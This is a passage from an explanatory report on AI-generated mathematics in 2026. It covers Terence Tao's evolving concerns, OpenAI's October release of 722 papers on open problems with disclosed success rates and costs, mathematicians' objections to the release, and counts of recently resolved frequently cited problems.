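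Tao wrote that some problems are certainly still too hard for AI, since there is no limit to how hard a mathematical problem can be. But he saw no clear boundary between those problems and the ones AI could solve. He attributed this to how fast the technology was changing and to AI companies' refusal to disclose their failures or explain how they got their results.

This is a large change from January, when Tao could at least say that the solved problems were among the easiest and that the median problem was out of reach. He still complained that failures went unreported. In January that was a reason to think AI was weaker than it looked, but in September it was one reason nobody could say what AI was unable to do, which matters a great deal to someone choosing a problem to spend years on.

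Tao had also grown more worried about the effect on mathematicians. In the spring he had described AI's work on long lists of problems as something people didn't want to do themselves. In a September passage quoted by Willison, he wrote that people were mining the supply of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumor that someone was working on a problem could set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, which would reverse centuries of open science.

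### OpenAI's release of October

OpenAI's 6 October release contains 722 papers on 372 open problems, which is why Epoch AI describes it as "over 700 proofs". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI organized the results into 372 groups, which means many problems have more than one paper.

The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width beside that line. The model ruled them out in strips on both sides that together cover a quarter of the area in question. In Proofs and Prompts, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, the full hypothesis had been proved too.

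The release partly answered the criticisms in Tao's lecture. OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so outsiders could calculate a success rate of about 9 percent, or 6 percent for complete solutions. Leech and colleagues contrast the overall rate with the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

OpenAI also said that each result took, on average, computing time equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, including the failures would make the cost per result about ten times higher.

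The release contained much less about how the model worked. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, along with summaries of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", a label that Leech and colleagues say is wrong. The result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average may not apply to it.

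In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew nothing about the model's design or training, or about whether it had used Lean to correct its proofs as it went. He therefore thought they couldn't tell whether the same abilities would be useful outside mathematics. He also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, but that goes too far because OpenAI had said how many problems it tried.

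About 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for new mathematics.

The day after the release, Tao published a guest post on his blog by a group of mathematicians who objected to it. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) says that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and that OpenAI had ignored an independent advisory group's main recommendation that AI companies should not test advanced problems on their internal models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had consulted the same group and used its advice about how to release results. Tao's decision to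 publish the statement doesn't mean he agreed with all of it. But the statement raises a concern close to the one in his September posts, that companies were using up problems that mathematicians had hoped to work on themselves.

The release also accounts for many of the 17 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures that people and AI systems had solved by 29 October. These solutions don't count toward any model's score, because OpenAI used an unreleased model and did not follow the benchmark's rules. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase from 2 to 17 came from a better model and how much from different budgets, repeated attempts or being allowed to write proofs without Lean.

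### The most discussed open problems

Bloom alone chose his 68 conjectures, and all of them came from one list. On 2 December, djbinder published a broader count, based on a ranking of open problems from all of mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when at most four were resolved in any single year.

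These problems have received a lot of attention. Being mentioned often shows that many mathematicians knew about a problem, and any of them who saw an easy solution would have had good reason to publish it. Frequent mentions don't prove that the problem is hard, though, since papers may cite it because it is useful or easy to state.

The count is also relevant to Gowers's relief in May at learning that the unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof. Among the 300 most discussed problems, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with about a quarter of the results people had found over the previous decade.
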